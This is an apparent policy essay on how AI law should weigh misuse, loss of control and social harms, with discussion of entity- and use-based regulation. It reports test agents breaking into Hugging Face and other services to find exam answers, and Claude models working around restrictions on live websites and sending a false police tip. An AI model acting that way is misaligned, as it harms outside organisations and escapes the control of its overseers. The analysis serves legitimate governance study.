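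OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests, as capability evaluators usually do. Agents that could not solve a problem searched other companies' computers for the answer. Between 10 and 12 July they got into Hugging Face, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Of the test's 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had found it. The intrusion therefore did not improve their scores.

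Hugging Face was the main victim, but the agents also used accounts on four other services and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI says that none of its own customers' data was affected. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later confirmed that it had never intended to release the most capable model involved.

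A misuse law that only required more testing could make such accidents more common. In this case, reducing the safeguards for a test left a model skilled at hacking with fewer restraints. Supporters could answer by adding a duty to contain models during tests, which Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants in the FRONTIER Act. That would be sensible, but its purpose would be to prevent loss of control rather than misuse.

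### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic has disclosed similar problems. In the summer, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about Claude's actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

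In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so a law that covered only the most powerful models could have missed this incident.

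### Did the law reach these incidents?

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, the digitalisation expert at the think tank cep, concludes that the intrusion probably falls outside the Act's duty to report serious incidents, because OpenAI had never put the model on the market. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on ordinary ones. The public knows only what the companies chose to disclose about the AI incidents.

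The European Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not police the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when it escaped from a test.

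Scannell's reading fits the wording of the exemption better, but it would oddly give a developer fewer duties to strangers when it runs an unfinished model without safeguards than when it sells a finished one with them. The Commission may also have a second argument, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, copied some private data from Hugging Face during the same incident. If that model was already on the EU market, the exemption may protect OpenAI less for that part of the incident.

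Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the investigation on 14 October. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for more. In its first requests to leading developers, the Office asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January, while the Commission said it was still assessing the replies.

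The strongest sanctions do not suit this kind of case. In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, mentioned its power to recall models. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. But OpenAI had never sold the model that did most of the damage, so there was nothing to recall. A fine would still be possible if the Commission's reading prevails.

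Companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work, such as writing code for their next product. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act can cover this use, because it applies to systems that a developer puts into service for its own use in the EU. Models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research remain exempt. On this reading, the Act would cover an unreleased model that engineers in Munich use to improve a shopping assistant, but not a model built and used only to study how neural networks work. Apollo Research accepts that the question is still open.

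California's SB 53 is clearer because it explicitly covers catastrophic risk from internal use, but the known harm at Hugging Face was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. A legal nonprofit has instead sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Hacking laws usually target people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and no person at OpenAI decided to enter this one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

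In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents. Its broad powers are designed for companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, but Hugging Face was not harmed as a consumer of the model that attacked it.

### Is loss of control a better centre?

The best argument for putting loss of control at the centre of the law is that the usual defences against crime do not work on it. The threat of prison does not deter a model, and identity checks on customers do not help when no customer is involved. The danger also grows as companies let agents work for longer with less supervision. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

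Supporters of a misuse law can reply that criminals have so far done more damage. The attackers who used ARTEX stole the personal data of tens of thousands of people in South Korea alone, while the agents at Hugging Face took a limited amount of private data in pursuit of a test score. Tests for misuse are also further advanced. A tester can establish that a model can break into a network, but predicting whether it will do so unasked is harder, especially if the model recognises the test.

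The comparison of damage may understate the risk from accidents, because companies have more reason to hide their own accidents than a bank has to hide a theft. In October the Commission's scientific advisers warned that many incidents may go unreported. The damage so far has also been small partly because these agents were searching for exam answers, although their access would have allowed them to do much worse.

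Still, uncertainty about a model's intentions is a reason to rely less on tests of its character and more on barriers that work regardless. A developer can isolate its test computers, limit what its agents can access and monitor them as they work. Requiring these measures would be less burdensome than it might seem, because the developer already owns the computers and does not have to invade customers' privacy.

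### Harm without a malicious user

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview. Among the qualified applicants are 2,000 men and 2,000 women. The model selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women, so

2,000 × (0.50 − 0.45) = 100

qualified women lose an interview they would have had at the men's rate. The employer may have no idea. A red team looking for jailbreaks would find nothing wrong, since each rejection looks reasonable alone and the pattern appears only when someone compares the two groups.

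Children can also be harmed without anyone misusing a model. A lonely 13-year-old may talk to a chatbot for hours every night because it always agrees with him. He is not misusing it, and the company may have trained the model to be agreeable simply because customers like that.

American frontier AI laws leave out both cases. They also leave out most fraud, even though fraud is misuse. The EU's Code of Practice covers risks that California's definition of catastrophic risk does not list, such as harmful manipulation of large populations. A campaign that changed the result of an election with false stories might kill nobody and destroy no property, but it could count as a systemic risk in Europe.

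Even the Code would probably not cover one employer's biased interviews, because a systemic risk has to be able to spread at scale. The AI Act deals with such cases through separate rules on how people use AI. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and imposes duties such as human oversight on high-risk uses in employment and healthcare, as Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so most of its AI rules on hiring are not yet in force, although its duties on advanced models are.

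The critics' best argument is that harms such as discrimination and fraud are already common, and that a law about rare disasters will not help the people who suffer them. Supporters of a misuse-centred law reply that other laws are better suited to these harms. Discrimination and fraud are illegal with or without AI, and an employment regulator, unlike the model's developer, can see whom a company rejected. Adding every social harm to a frontier law would also spread a small number of expert evaluators over far more work.

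That answer is convincing for hiring but weaker for traits that the developer builds into the model, such as a tendency to flatter, because a parent or a school cannot retrain the model. The developer can measure such a tendency once, before millions of people use the model. A separate consumer or child-safety law could require this measurement without treating every biased decision as a matter of catastrophic risk.

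### Should the law attach to the company?

Many of the rules described so far apply to models that pass a compute threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI. They chose spending because it changes more slowly than training methods and is easier for legislators to follow.

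One argument for supervising AI developers as whole companies, rather than approving each model, is that a hosted model is more like a bank account than a pill. A pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each drug. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A hosted model's safety likewise depends every day on the company's monitoring, security and staff.

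Rules about single models can miss several dangers:

- A spy may steal a training method instead of a model, and use it to build a powerful model abroad.
- A hostile employee may sabotage the company's safety systems, or executives may quietly abolish the committee that oversees them.
- Hundreds of small models may work together, each of them below the compute threshold.
- A skilled agent that knows little biology may be able to consult a weaker model that knows a great deal.

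The Hugging Face incident a year later supports this argument. The agents were dangerous partly because they shared discoveries across tests that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and because a warning inside the company did not reach the people who needed it. Testing one copy of the model would have revealed neither problem.

Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found, and separately before any decision likely to add much risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject applying the law only once a model shows a dangerous property, since that would reward a company for not looking for one.

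A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one. A harder objection is that smaller firms can also cause great harm. A developer that spends $200 million a year and publishes the weights of a model six months behind the best would be exempt, even though criminals might prefer its model to any closed one. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for a world in which dangerous abilities have spread widely.

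Supporters of a misuse law need not reject the proposal to supervise the largest developers as companies, because it concerns whom to regulate, not which harms to prevent. A legislature could adopt that proposal and also require any firm to test a highly capable model before publishing it.

### Should the law attach to the use?

The case for regulating uses is that the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. It may help a novelist with a plot and wrongly refuse a patient's insurance claim. Rules for insurers leave developers free to experiment, and they apply whether the insurer uses a closed model or an open one from abroad. The insurance regulator also knows insurance and can see what happened to the patients.

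Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this approach is as light as it sounds. They cite Texas's HB 1709, a bill under consideration until March 2025, which would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions with a material effect on access to jobs, loans, healthcare and similar things. They argue that its wide definition of a decision could have covered an employer who merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The employer in their example is a small business, and by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that use AI, but a larger employer could have had the same problem.

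A narrower bill could avoid that result by covering only final decisions about people. A more basic weakness of use-based rules against misuse is that criminals will not comply with requirements such as filing an impact assessment. These rules also do little against loss of control, since an insurer cannot detect a hidden tendency a model acquired in training.

### Shared tools and conflicting aims

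A legislature does not need a separate system for each harm, because several measures serve more than one aim.

| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | Show what a criminal could do with the model | Show what damage the model could do alone | Little use |
| Security of weights | Keeps thieves out | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Little use |
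| Incident reports | Reveal new criminal methods | Reveal escapes during tests and internal work | Useful if the damage threshold is low |
| Monitoring | Checks customers' requests | Checks the company's own agents | Compares results for different groups |
| Refusals and filters | Main protection for a hosted model | Offer limited help, and testers often switch them off | Block some harmful content |
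| Keeping a model internal | Excludes outside users, but not thieves or staff | Leaves the danger inside the company | Protects the public from direct use |

The last measure causes the sharpest conflict. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in their own tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought training should stop.

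For a law concerned only with outside misusers, keeping the model internal would be an excellent result. Suppose that a public model has a 2% chance each month of enabling a serious crime, and that the company's own use of it has a 0.5% chance each month of causing a serious accident. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − (0.98 × 0.995)^12 ≈ 26% with release, and 1 − 0.995^12 ≈ 6% without it.

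Holding the model back is much safer in this example, but a regulator who counted only crimes by customers would record the remaining risk as zero. The company might also give its own agents the computing power it would otherwise sell to customers. If that tripled the monthly chance of an accident to 1.5%, the yearly risk would rise to about 17%, eliminating most of the benefit of holding the model back.

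Anthropic similarly said in its response to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. METR argues that secrecy also prevents people outside the company from preparing for an ability they do not know exists, and that a few employees should not decide in secret how to use a very powerful system. But publishing everything about an internal model would show thieves what is worth stealing, so METR would let developers withhold details while disclosing dangerous abilities and the measures they take against them.

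One remedy is to make duties start when employees begin to use a model, whether or not the company ever sells it. California's duty to report on internal use does this in part. Even a duty that began with internal use would have come late in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, while OpenAI was still training them.
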